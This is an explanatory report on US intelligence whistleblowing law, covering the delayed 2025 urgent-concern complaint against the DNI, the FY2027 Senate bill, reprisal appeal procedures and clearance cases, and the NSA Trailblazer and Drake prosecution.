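|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The complainant gives the ICIG a one-page complaint |
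| 21 May | The complainant completes the submission, which now includes highly classified evidence |
| 4 June | The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot determine whether they appear credible |
| 6 June | The complainant gives notice of a plan to contact the committees, and the ICIG's lawyer asks the DNI's acting general counsel for security direction |
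| 9 June | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds that the first allegation does not appear credible and still cannot assess the second |
| 16 October | Christopher Fox takes office as inspector general |
| 21 November | The complainant's lawyers write to Gabbard to ask for security direction |
| 4 December | Fox raises the matter with Gabbard, who promises direction as soon as practicable |
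| 30 January 2026 | Gabbard gives final approval for the ICIG to send the complaint to Congress |
| 2 February | The ICIG begins showing the complaint to the Gang of Eight |

Because Johnson had not found the complaint credible, Gabbard had no duty to forward it, but the complainant had the right to approach the committees directly. Johnson's second decision did not affect this right, as Fox later confirmed. The complainant's lawyers say nobody told them or their client about that decision until February 2026. To approach the committees, the complainant still needed security direction from the DNI, whom the complaint was about. The ICIG's lawyer asked about this direction at least once a month from June on.

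### Why it took eight months

Gabbard's office denied withholding the complaint. It told the Associated Press that the classified details had required an extensive legal review and that the autumn government shutdown had caused further delay. Fox gave similar reasons and also cited the change of inspector general.

The complaint was difficult to handle. Fox wrote that the intelligence report behind it was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern case. Only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had contained information so sensitive that it required hand delivery to Congress. The agency that produced the report would normally have shared such intelligence only orally, and only with the Gang of Eight.

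But these explanations do not cover the whole delay. The shutdown began in October and Fox took office that month, so neither explains the four months from June to September. The legal review might, but the DNI could have told the complainant how to arrange a secure meeting before settling every question about the document's classification.

Gabbard also told Fox in December that her former acting general counsel had never informed her that the security direction was outstanding, and that she had received no request from the ICIG, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. If she was right, a lawyer in her office held up the complaint for months by not passing on a message. Warner's account is hard to reconcile with hers. He said in February that it had taken the Gang of Eight "six months of negotiation"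 with the DNI to see the complaint, which would mean that talks began around August. Gabbard's staff may have conducted those talks without telling her about the security direction. But even after the December meeting, she took another eight weeks to approve delivery.

Her general counsel, Jack Dever, blamed the complainant, writing to the lawyers on 7 February that the complainant had taken the "unprecedented step" of putting highly classified intelligence on the intake form. The lawyers replied that the form had contained no compartmented information, which is restricted to people with special access. They said their client had supplied that material later because the ICIG's investigators asked for it and explained where and how to submit it. The public cannot see the form to check either account. If the lawyers are right, the complainant's cooperation with the investigators helped create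 the classification problem that later delayed the complaint.

The lawyers also pointed out that on 9 May 2025, between the first complaint and the full submission, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the ICIG's office while he continued to report to her. Gabbard's press secretary told the Washington Post that Kirk was there as part of the transition team and had found evidence of "intentional politicization" by the ICIG's staff. The lawyers do not allege that Kirk saw or interfered with the complaint. Still, an employee who wanted to report the DNI would have had good reason to hesitate if they learned that one of her advisers worked in the office that receives complaints.

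### Two inspectors general, two judgements

Johnson and Fox agreed that the allegation about the restricted report did not appear credible. Fox wrote that the complainant "could not have reasonably known" why officials had limited its distribution and had offered only speculation. He added that there are many legitimate reasons to restrict very sensitive intelligence. Crawford accepted this conclusion after reading the complaint and called the press coverage an attempt to smear Gabbard.

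The inspectors general disagreed about whether the allegations, if true, would be an urgent concern. Johnson thought they would. Fox wrote that he would "likely determine" that a similar complaint did not meet the definition, but that he had to respect his predecessor's lawful decision. The lawyers say their client understands the complaint differently from Fox, and they consider this another reason for the client to brief the committees in person.

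This disagreement could decide whether a similar complaint reaches Congress in future. Under Fox's reading, it would probably stop at the ICIG. Fox had been a senior adviser to the DNI before the Senate confirmed him, according to ODNI's *Inspector General*. That gives outsiders reason to examine his judgement closely, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. He also pressed for delivery of a complaint about his former superior, even though he considered the complaint weak.

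### What Congress was allowed to see

The ICIG delivered the complaint by hand to the Gang of Eight. Members could read it but had to return it and could not take notes. Some lawmakers and staff saw it on 2 February, and others later that week.

On 3 February Bakaj learned that the DNI's office had given guidance to the ICIG, but he wrote in Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026) that the complainant's side had still received no security direction. Bakaj, who is eligible for a Top Secret clearance, asked for access to the classified details. He also gave notice that if he received no direction by 6 February, he would offer both committees an unclassified briefing the following Monday.

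Dever replied that the DNI's office had met its obligations when the ICIG delivered the complaint to the Gang of Eight. He wrote that the law set no deadline for security direction in such a case and that the complainant could tell Congress only that the complaint existed. The lawyers conceded that Dever might be "technically correct" about the deadline but argued that no reasonable person would read the law as allowing an indefinite delay. They added that the right to reveal that a complaint exists is separate from the right to submit its contents to the committees. They asked for direction by 13 February and threatened to sue, though the statute's ban on judicial review would have been a serious obstacle.

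The lawyers had the better argument about whom the complainant could approach. The statute allows an employee to contact "either or both" intelligence committees, and only four members of the Gang of Eight sit on them. It makes no exception for highly sensitive complaints, because the holdback clause proposed in 1998 never became law. Letting committee leaders read the allegations was also different from letting the complainant speak to them, because they could not ask what evidence supported the allegations or whether Fox had described them correctly.

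The leaders also did not see all of the evidence. In a letter to Gabbard on 24 February, Warner and Himes wrote that the complaint was "heavily redacted" (*Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Members of the Gang of Eight had also asked for the underlying intelligence report. Gabbard's office told them it could not provide an unredacted copy because of an assertion of executive privilege, the doctrine that protects confidential discussions between a President and senior advisers.

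Warner and Himes called this use of the privilege unprecedented, because the intelligence agencies had long provided such reports to the committees. They asked whether Trump had asserted the privilege himself and, if not, who had. Press reports claimed that the intelligence involved discussions about Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. The two lawmakers could not confirm this, but argued that if it were true, the privilege could not apply, because Kushner was not a senior administration official. In *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, Bakaj told Bertrand that the mention of executive privilege suggested to him that the White House was involved. The obvious way to check this inference would be to read the unredacted report.

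The redactions also made the complaint harder to judge. It alleged that officials had restricted an intelligence report for political reasons. Without reading the report, the committee leaders could not easily tell whether its sources justified the restriction. Johnson and Fox may well have been right to doubt the allegation, but Congress had to rely largely on their word.

The complainant had been waiting more than eight months for security direction when Warner and Himes wrote. An acting DNI had replaced Gabbard by 22 June, according to *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

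### The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill

The Senate intelligence committee responded to part of this history in its annual bill authorising intelligence activities, S. 4615, which it approved by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026. When the committee published its report on 5 August, the bill was on the Senate calendar but not yet law. The House committee had approved its own bill by 24 July (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). Both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to the President. Congress enacted the previous year's intelligence bill as one division of a larger law, so these provisions could pass the same way.

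Section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would let employees contact the committees without security direction from the DNI if "the Director does not provide such direction" within seven calendar days of receiving the employee's statement of the complaint. Otherwise, employees would still need that direction. The section would make the same change for CIA employees who use their own agency's inspector general.

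The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the section differently, stating that inspectors general must provide the guidance within seven days. The bill gives inspectors general no such duty. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, is closer to the text when he describes a provision that stops the DNI and the CIA director from thwarting whistleblowers by denying them guidance. The committee's version would take the decision away from the DNI. Under the bill's text, the DNI would keep that decision but could no longer block an employee by doing nothing. If the bill became law, its text would prevail over the committee's summary.

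If section 306 had been in force in 2025, the DNI's deadline would have been 13 June, a week after the complainant gave notice. The complainant could then have approached either committee nearly eight months before the Gang of Eight saw the complaint. The complainant would still have needed to protect the classified details, but the committees have secure rooms and cleared staff and could have arranged a meeting.

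The section does not limit what the DNI may put in the direction, so a DNI could answer on the sixth day and tell the employee to speak only to the Gang of Eight. It would not have helped in 2019, when the inspector general found the complaint credible and the acting DNI did not forward it. It also does not amend one of the three statutes that contain the urgent concern procedure, the one that covers the inspectors general of other agencies, such as the NSA. An NSA employee could get the seven-day limit by going to the ICIG instead, but only if they knew about the difference beforehand.

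Section 608 would require an intelligence agency that makes a criminal referral of a current or former intelligence employee to the Justice Department to notify the intelligence committees on the same day and give them a summary. The committees would have received official notice of Gabbard's referral on 15 April and could have asked at once what offence she alleged. The section does not require evidence, outside approval or a delay before a referral, so it would alert the committees to a retaliatory referral but would not prevent it.

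The agency's general counsel would have to give the notice. Another part of the bill would let the DNI and the CIA director appoint their own general counsels, whom the President now nominates and the Senate confirms. In the 2025 case, the ICIG's request for security direction went to the DNI's acting general counsel, and Gabbard said it never reached her. The bill would therefore give the DNI more control over an office that can delay a complaint.

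Wyden proposed an amendment to restore whistleblower protections that the committee had included in earlier bills, in some cases for five years. The committee rejected it by 9 votes to 8, with all nine Republicans against and the seven Democrats and Angus King, an independent, in favour. Wyden called the result a retreat from a long-standing bipartisan approach. He and Senator Martin Heinrich later voted against the whole bill, but they attributed their votes to certain classified activities and the committee's refusal to debate them.

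Wyden welcomed section 306 but objected that whistleblowers would still have to let the directors see the details of their complaints, which some may fear will lead to reprisal. The seven-day deadline starts only when the employee provides a statement of the complaint, so it doesn't help an employee who keeps the details from the DNI. Even without a name, the statement's contents may be enough to identify the employee if the complaint concerns a report that very few people have read.

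## Protection against reprisal in the intelligence agencies

Employees can still lose a promotion, a job or a security clearance for using an official channel. The urgent concern procedure gives them only the right to file another complaint. Separate rules, most from 2012 or later, forbid intelligence agencies to punish employees for protected disclosures and let employees appeal. The appeal begins inside the accused agency. If it reaches a panel of outside inspectors general, the panel can only make a recommendation to the head of that agency.

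### Why ordinary whistleblower law leaves intelligence staff out

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it excludes everyone who works in the intelligence community. An employee the Act covers, such as a meat inspector whom the Department of Agriculture demotes for reporting fraud, can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that can order the department to reverse the demotion. The inspector can then appeal to a federal court.

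Secrecy is the main reason for the difference. A hearing about why the CIA demoted an officer might have to cover what the officer was working on, and the judge and lawyers might not have clearance to hear it. But Congress did not create a secret equivalent of the board. The 2010 law that established the ICIG did forbid reprisal against employees who complained to that office, unless they knew the complaint was false or did not care whether it was true. The law gave agencies no standards for applying the ban.

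### What the agencies may not do

President Obama issued the first detailed protections in October 2012, in Presidential Policy Directive 19. The directive forbids managers to take a "personnel action" against an intelligence employee because of a protected disclosure. According to ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?*, personnel actions include demotions, transfers, poor performance reviews, pay cuts and orders to undergo psychiatric testing. The directive also forbids agencies to take away an employee's security clearance for the same reason.

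A later President could have withdrawn the directive, but in 2014 Congress wrote its main provisions into the intelligence authorisation law for that fiscal year. The directive had covered disclosures to supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general and the DNI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2014 law's protections against retaliatory personnel actions also covered disclosures to the congressional intelligence committees and their members. The law also protected disclosures of "mismanagement", where the directive had required "gross mismanagement".

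Both texts protect employees who warn of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee may therefore be protected for reporting a lawful but dangerous practice to a supervisor, even if the report would not qualify for the urgent concern route to Congress. Under the U.S. Code's rules on clearances, an agency cannot deny protection because the employee made the disclosure orally, while off duty or as part of the job, or because the supervisor who heard it had taken part in the wrongdoing.

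The 2014 law did not mention contractors, although many people with access to secrets work for private companies. Senator Claire McCaskill introduced bills to protect them in 2015 and 2017, but neither got past the Senate intelligence committee. Congress extended the protections to contractors in January 2018, in a section of a surveillance law. According to ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections*, the definition of a personnel action now covers contractors' employees as well as the agencies' own staff.

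The definition of a personnel action does not mention criminal referrals, such as the one that followed the 2019 complaint. The broader ban of 2010 might cover a retaliatory referral, but the appeal process described below handles only personnel actions and clearances.

### Following one claim to its final decision

Suppose an engineer at a satellite ground station warns a supervisor that the backup batteries could start a fire that spreads to nearby homes. No regulation covers the batteries. A month later, the station's managers transfer the engineer to a records office and cancel a planned promotion. The engineer believes the warning is the reason.

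The claim goes first to the agency's own inspector general. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *External Review Panel Procedures* (2020) set out a test that is fairly generous to employees. The engineer must have made a protected disclosure that contributed to a personnel action against them, but it need not have been the only reason for the action. The agency can still win if it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have transferred the engineer anyway.

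If the inspector general finds reprisal, the agency head must consider the recommended remedy but does not have to accept it. An engineer dissatisfied with the final decision can ask the ICIG to convene an external review panel. Directive 19 introduced these panels, and Congress put them into statute in December 2019.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | Weak point for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
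| Agency review | The agency's inspector general, then the agency head | Varies by agency | The agency judges itself, and its head can reject a finding of reprisal |
| Request for a panel | The engineer | 60 days after the agency's final written decision | The engineer must complete the agency's process first |
| Initial assessment | The ICIG | 30 days for the agency's inspector general to supply documents, then 90 days from a complete file | The ICIG can decline to convene a panel |
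| Panel review | Three inspectors general | 270 days | The panel can only recommend a remedy |
| Response | The agency head | 90 days | The agency again decides its own case |

If everyone takes the full time allowed, the last four stages take 540 days, or about 18 months, in addition to the agency's own investigation. They take longer if the ICIG asks for more documents.

The engineer has no right to a panel, because the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* leaves the decision to the ICIG's discretion. During the initial assessment, the ICIG looks for a mistake of fact or law that could have changed the outcome, new evidence the engineer could not have presented earlier, or basic unfairness.

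A panel is much more independent of the agency than the earlier review, although all its members still belong to the executive branch. The Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) normally chairs it, and a computer program draws the other two members from 11 inspectors general, excluding the one whose agency is involved. If the ICIG has a conflict of interest, another inspector general takes over. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the ICIG handed over one request because it had conducted the investigation that the employee was challenging.

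The panel may gather new evidence, but it can also decide the case from the existing file. It must uphold the original decision unless it finds a serious error, important new evidence or an injustice. On questions of fact, the decision stands if "substantial evidence" supports it, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept even if other reasonable people would disagree. The first investigation is therefore very important. If the agency's investigators never spoke to the engineer's colleagues, the file may contain little except the managers' explanation.

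If the panel finds reprisal, it can recommend that the agency return the engineer to the old job, or as close to it as practicable. The agency head must give the recommendation "full consideration" and report their action to the panel and the DNI. The DNI must notify the President if the agency head fails to reply, but a reply that nothing will change meets the requirement. The ICIG reports the panels' recommendations and the agencies' responses to the intelligence committees each year, so Congress should at least learn about a refusal.

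### When a watchdog is accused of reprisal

The process depends heavily on the agency's inspector general, who may also be the person accused. In 2016 an external panel found that George Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general, had retaliated against an NSA employee. The NSA's director proposed to dismiss Ellard, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, later reversed the finding.

The case shows that a favourable finding guarantees an employee little. The employee had persuaded three inspectors general from outside the NSA, but the department could overturn their conclusion without going to a court or a second panel. Ellard was entitled to contest an accusation that could end his career, and the reversal may have been correct, but the public cannot compare the panel's evidence with the department's reasons.

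Andrew Bakaj, the lawyer who later represented both the 2019 and the 2025 complainants, had a similar dispute with the CIA inspector general's office, where he once worked. According to NTD's *Ukraine Complaint Is an Anomaly in a System That Repeatedly Failed Whistleblowers*, he had reported that colleagues there manipulated evidence. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the CIA office had opened an investigation of Bakaj in retaliation for his cooperation with an official working for the ICIG. Bakaj won, but the case ended more than five years after his removal from the office.

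### Losing a security clearance

Almost every intelligence job requires a clearance, so an agency can end an employee's career by revoking their clearance, without accusing them of misconduct or poor work. A contractor's employee may be even worse off, because the company may have no unclassified work to offer.

An employee who suspects reprisal has 90 days to appeal to the agency itself. But the agency can first suspend the employee's security clearance while it investigates. The employee cannot appeal the suspension unless it lasts more than a year, and even then cannot appeal if the agency head certifies that more time is needed to prevent imminent harm to national security. Under the U.S. Code, agencies must let whistleblowers keep their employment status during an appeal "to the extent practicable". Employees whose clearance is suspended may still have a salary, but they cannot read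 the documents they need for their work.

The agency also needs less proof to defend a clearance decision. It has to show only that it more likely than not would have acted anyway, whereas for the engineer's transfer it needed clear and convincing evidence. A panel must also give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat to national security. If the agency revokes the engineer's clearance over debts it has known about for years, the panel can ask why they became a problem just after the warning about the batteries, but it has much less freedom to decide that they are not a serious risk. Even if the engineer wins, the panel may only recommend that the agency reconsider the engineer's eligibility and take other corrective action.

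### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

Courts offer little help with clearances because of a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed required procedures, but could not decide whether Egan deserved a clearance. It reasoned that granting a clearance requires predicting whether a person might compromise secrets, and that the executive branch has the authority and expertise to make that prediction. The Court left room for Congress to authorize such review.

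Lower courts have applied *Egan* to people who say that an agency had an unlawful motive, although Egan was not a whistleblower and the case did not concern reprisal. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington considered the case of an FBI employee who failed three polygraph tests, lost his clearance and was then fired because his job required it. He argued that the FBI had acted because of his race, his national origin and his protected speech. Judge Katsas wrote that *Egan* barred the court from reviewing any of these claims, including the constitutional ones.

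The doctrine also applies to private employers. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes a contractor's former employee who sued under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government that also protects people who report such fraud. The court held that it had no jurisdiction because the claim depended on the employee's loss of a clearance. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* reports that the Seventh Circuit has since ruled against a worker on a slightly different legal basis, treating *Egan* as a limit on what a court may review rather than on its jurisdiction.

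Critics think these courts have read far too much into *Egan*. POGO's *Whistleblower Advocates to Congress* (2023) cites former appeals court judge Michael Luttig, who argued that the Supreme Court had decided only whether a particular statute let the board review clearances. It also quotes a district court's view that a complete ban on judicial review "places more weight on that discussion than it can bear". On this reading, a judge could ask whether an agency had punished an employee for a lawful disclosure, and would not have to decide whether the employee was trustworthy.

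The two questions are difficult to separate in practice, because a court cannot judge whether the agency would have revoked the clearance anyway without forming some view of how serious the supposed risk was. But a court can assess some evidence of motive without judging the risk, such as an email in which a manager proposes a security review to silence someone. Whistleblowers also face an obstacle besides *Egan*. When Congress banned retaliatory clearance decisions in 2014, it could have let employees enforce the ban in court, but it provided neither judicial review nor a right to sue.

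AI companies can also make it impossible for an employee to do their job by taking away access to models, code and test results. A court need not defer to a private company's explanation the way *Egan* requires it to defer to the government's.

### How the inspectors general have performed

In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the ICIG and the inspectors general's offices at five of the largest intelligence agencies. GAO analysed how long investigations took, interviewed 39 investigators and read selected files on reprisal cases and senior officials.

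The offices received 5,794 complaints of all kinds between October 2016 and September 2018 and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. By August 2019 they had closed 873 of the investigations. These took an average of 113 to 410 days, depending on the office. The 87 still open had lasted 589 days on average. Four offices aimed to finish within 180 days, but the ICIG and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had set no general target.

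Three offices did not consistently document that they had notified complainants in the reprisal cases GAO examined. These notices tell employees about their rights and the progress of their case, and an employee has only 60 days after the final decision to request a panel. GAO made 23 recommendations. By November 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's office had adopted time limits and a better system for recording notices. The ICIG was still working on its new investigations manual in July 2022 and blamed staff shortages for part of the delay.

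GAO's figures cover all complaints, including allegations of fraud and false timesheets, and its published summary does not include how often the offices found reprisal. The best-known figure on that comes from an unfinished review by the ICIG's office. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation* made the review public in 2018.

The ICIG's inspectors spent six months examining 190 reprisal cases at six agencies, including the CIA and the NSA. According to The Daily Beast, the agencies had found in favour of the whistleblower once, in a case that took 742 days. Some cases were still open, including one from 2010. The inspectors found that appeals to external panels almost never happened. They wrote that employees had "minimal chance" of getting an agency to confirm a complaint unless the agencies began following the legal standards for reprisal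 investigations.

In April 2017, when the report was nearly complete, the acting head of the ICIG's office, Wayne Stone, stopped the work and locked away the documents. Former officials told The Daily Beast that he did so after learning that one of the inspectors was suing the CIA as a whistleblower. That was a conflict of interest and a reason to treat the unfinished findings with some caution. But Stone could have replaced the inspector and had someone else check the files. By stopping the review, he left the agencies and their critics without a reliable answer.

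### Recent cases and the queue for panels

The Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) investigates some reprisal claims itself, mainly from staff of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It reported completing six such investigations between October 2025 and March 2026. It rejected five of the claims and partly confirmed one, from an employee who said that ODNI had failed to pay them for some work and had twice refused them a promotion.

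One rejected claim came from a contractor who accused two ODNI employees of revoking computer access and urging the contractor's company to end the contract. Four of the six have case numbers from 2023, so they probably took about two years or more.

Few employees ask for an external panel, and those who do may have a long wait:

| | October 2024 to March 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
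| New requests | 10 | 5 |
| Requests closed | 3 | 3 |
| Requests under assessment | 27 | 28 |
| Panel activity | No decisions issued | One panel open, waiting for members |

If the ICIG kept closing three requests every six months, it would need more than four and a half years to close 28, even if nobody submitted another. Its 90-day limit for the initial assessment does not prevent such delays, because the 90 days start only when the file is complete. The ICIG expects its lawyers, who took over the requests in February 2026, to decide cases faster.

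### What a low success rate can prove

One success in 190 cases suggests bias but does not prove it, because we would also need to know how many of the employees had really suffered reprisal. If ten had, the agencies failed nine of them, but if only one had, the agencies may have decided every case correctly. Some employees sincerely but wrongly blame a decision on their disclosure, and others may file a claim to delay a dismissal they deserve. The 190 cases also include some that were still open and might have ended in the employee's favour.

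Two federal law enforcement agencies have similarly low rates, according to GAO figures cited in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives upheld none of 104 retaliation claims, and the Marshals Service upheld one of 110. Most of these claims went through the discrimination complaint system, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that a low rate is not unique to intelligence agencies, but it does not show that any of these agencies judged claims fairly.

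The rate also leaves out people who never complained. An employee who watches a colleague wait two years and lose may decide to keep quiet, and an agency where everyone was too afraid to complain would have no reprisal cases to count.

A better test would be for outsiders to re-examine a sample of closed cases and see whether they reach the same conclusions. The ICIG's inspectors were doing something close to this when Stone stopped them. Their criticism that the agencies were not applying the legal standards is more informative than the single success, because it concerns how investigators handled the claims and does not depend on how many were sound.

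### Should these disputes go to court?

The agencies have a serious argument for keeping clearance disputes out of court. A mistaken decision to trust someone can expose an informant or an entire surveillance programme, and the evidence against an employee may be secret. If an agency revokes an employee's clearance because a source inside a foreign spy service reports that the employee has been meeting that service's officers, it cannot explain its decision in open court without endangering the source. The agency might then have to drop its defence and pay compensation to someone it had good reason to distrust. An employee facing dismissal could exploit this by threatening to demand secret evidence.

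POGO replies that the current system leaves enforcement to the people who allowed the retaliation, and it wants independent adjudicators who can grant relief. Secrecy alone does not rule out independent adjudication, since federal judges already handle classified evidence in criminal trials, using closed hearings and unclassified summaries. McCaskill's 2015 bill for contractors also included measures to protect classified information in court.

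The FBI provides a partial test, because it handles many secrets but has separate whistleblower rules. Its employees can seek corrective action from the Merit Systems Protection Board. But GAO found that the Justice Department took seven years to update its regulations, and it asked Congress to consider clarifying when employees may go to the board. Still, Congress evidently did not think that independent review of FBI personnel decisions would put the bureau's secrets at unacceptable risk.

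The agencies' argument is much weaker for demotions, transfers and pay than for clearances. A tribunal could decide whether managers had punished the engineer for the warning about the batteries without deciding whom the agency should trust with secrets. Even in a clearance case, Congress could let a tribunal award lost pay while the agency kept control over access to classified information. The employee would not get the old job back, but the agency would no longer have the final say on whether it owed compensation.

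## When the official channel was used or bypassed: the NSA surveillance cases

In 2002, five people who knew the NSA well complained through an official channel about an expensive surveillance project. Auditors agreed with much of the complaint, but the FBI later searched the homes of all five, and the Justice Department prosecuted one of them. The first detailed protections against reprisal in the intelligence agencies came in 2012. In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, went to journalists instead of an inspector general. Courts later ruled against one of the programmes he revealed, while the House intelligence committee accused him of greatly harming national security.

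### The complaint about Trailblazer

Around 2000 the NSA wanted better ways to find useful intelligence in the growing traffic on digital networks. Some of its staff had built a system called ThinThread, but the agency's leaders preferred Trailblazer, a larger project that relied mainly on commercial technology and was not due to operate until fiscal 2009. According to emptywheel's *Thomas Drake*, ThinThread automatically encrypted data about Americans and Trailblazer did not.

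William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, who had worked on ThinThread, retired from the NSA in October 2001. The Cato Institute reports that they feared the agency was using their technology against the American people. They tried and failed to interest Congress's joint inquiry into the 11 September 2001 attacks. In September 2002, they and Diane Roark, a former staff member of the House intelligence committee, complained through the hotline of the Pentagon's inspector general, whose remit includes the NSA.

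Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive who had taken charge of what remained of ThinThread, became the main source for the resulting audit. He did not sign the complaint, according to Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration's War on Leaks* (2011). He had already raised his concerns with senior NSA officials and with members of Congress and their staff. The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) reports that he asked the inspector general's office to keep his role anonymous because he still worked at the agency.

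The group's hotline complaint alleged waste, fraud and abuse, which inspectors general routinely investigate. It did not cover the group's other worry, the fear of domestic spying that had led three of the complainants to retire. The auditors then limited their work to how the NSA had acquired the two systems, and did not set out to determine whether the agency was spying on Americans.

### What the auditors found

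The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004 and issued a Top Secret report in December 2004. The public version of the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) is heavily censored, but three of the four allegations are partly legible. The complainants said that Trailblazer wasted money, that the NSA disregarded solutions to urgent security needs, and that the agency altered or suppressed studies.

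The main findings favoured the complainants. POGO's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes the auditors' conclusion that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the intelligence available from global networks. The auditors also warned that the agency's long-term solution might be less capable, take longer to develop and cost significantly more. An outside study ordered by the House intelligence committee had already criticised Trailblazer in July 2001 for its poor execution and expense.

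The legible passages support the criticism of Trailblazer more clearly than the case for replacing it with ThinThread. A test team that evaluated ThinThread in March 2002 wanted the NSA to take several steps before deploying it, including writing the user and technical documentation.

The NSA's director rejected two of the auditors' six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. He replied that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and that he was confident in what the agency had done. The NSA did agree to an independent review before the next major decision on Trailblazer. Pentagon rules required the disputed recommendations to be settled promptly, but in their final report the auditors could only revise some of the wording and ask for more comments by 15 January 2005.

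The auditors also recorded that many of the people they interviewed had asked not to be identified "for fear of management reprisal", even though answering questions in an official audit is about as cautious a form of disclosure as the system offers.

The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after reportedly spending more than a billion dollars on it. The audit may have contributed to that decision, but the project's delays and overspending were reason enough. The inspector general did not publish the report. Sources told Washingtonian that the group then realised official channels would not bring their concerns the attention they had hoped for. POGO obtained a copy of the report through a freedom of information request in 2011, more than six years after the auditors finished.

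### The searches and the prosecution

In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA had been monitoring some Americans' international communications without warrants. Investigators looking for the newspaper's sources suspected the people behind the Trailblazer complaint. FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark in July 2007 and Drake's home that November. Prosecutors never charged the first four.

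Drake had exchanged hundreds of emails, though not about the wiretapping, with Siobhan Gorman of *The Baltimore Sun*, who wrote about the NSA's management problems. In a *New Yorker* passage that emptywheel quotes, he admitted sending Gorman material he had cut and pasted from secret documents, but insisted that none of it was classified. Because Drake used both the official channel and the press, his prosecution was not simply a punishment for talking to an inspector general.

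The charges were nevertheless closely connected to the audit. In 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten felony counts, some of them under the Espionage Act. The Espionage Act counts accused him of keeping national defence information without authorisation, not of passing it to anyone. According to POGO, most of them concerned documents related to his cooperation with the inspector general. Making a cleared disclosure does not entitle a whistleblower to keep the paperwork at home. Someone who helps auditors for more than a year is likely to accumulate notes and copies, and prosecutors can treat each as a separate offence.

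In June 2011, just before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten counts against Drake, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. Aftergood (2011) describes the sentencing hearing in *Handling of Drake Leak Case was "Unconscionable," Court Said*. The prosecutor, William Welch, asked for a fine of $50,000 to deter other officials, or at least $10,000 to cancel out a prize that Drake had received for whistleblowing. Judge Richard Bennett refused to fine Drake because he had already suffered "financial devastation", and sentenced him to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service.

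Bennett also criticised the government for waiting two and a half years after the search to bring charges, which he called "unconscionable". Welch said he could not explain the delay. Drake avoided prison, but he had lost his job at the NSA and spent years under investigation. A potential whistleblower would have to consider those consequences even if they expected to win in court.

### Who gave the Justice Department Drake's name?

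John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, had handled Drake's disclosures there. The office dismissed Crane in 2013. In 2016 he publicly alleged that former colleagues had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department, withheld and perhaps destroyed evidence after the indictment, and lied to a federal judge about it. If investigators learned of Drake through the office that had promised him anonymity, the official channel helped cause his prosecution.

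According to Government Executive's *Fired Pentagon Whistleblower Goes Public in Attack on IG's Office* (2016), Crane accused Lynne Halbrooks, a former acting inspector general, and Henry Shelley, the office's general counsel, of retaliating against Drake. Halbrooks called the allegations false, and Shelley also denied wrongdoing. The NSA denied retaliating against Drake, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon likely destroyed evidence NSA whistle-blower case*.

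During the prosecution, Drake's lawyers asked for records of his cooperation with the audit. The Justice Department told the judge that the inspector general's office had destroyed most of the paper copies under a standard policy. Drake's later lawyers claimed that the office had broken its normal policy to impede the case. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblower disclosures, found enough evidence to justify an investigation and referred the matter to the Justice Department's inspector general in March 2016.

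That investigation took two years. According to Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018), the Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence that the Pentagon office had improperly destroyed documents related to the audit. Special Counsel Henry Kerner accepted this finding as reasonable, although his staff had concerns about whether the office had followed proper procedures for preserving records. He also concluded that Pentagon officials had corrected their earlier incorrect statements about the destruction. Crane accused both offices of shielding inspectors general from scrutiny.

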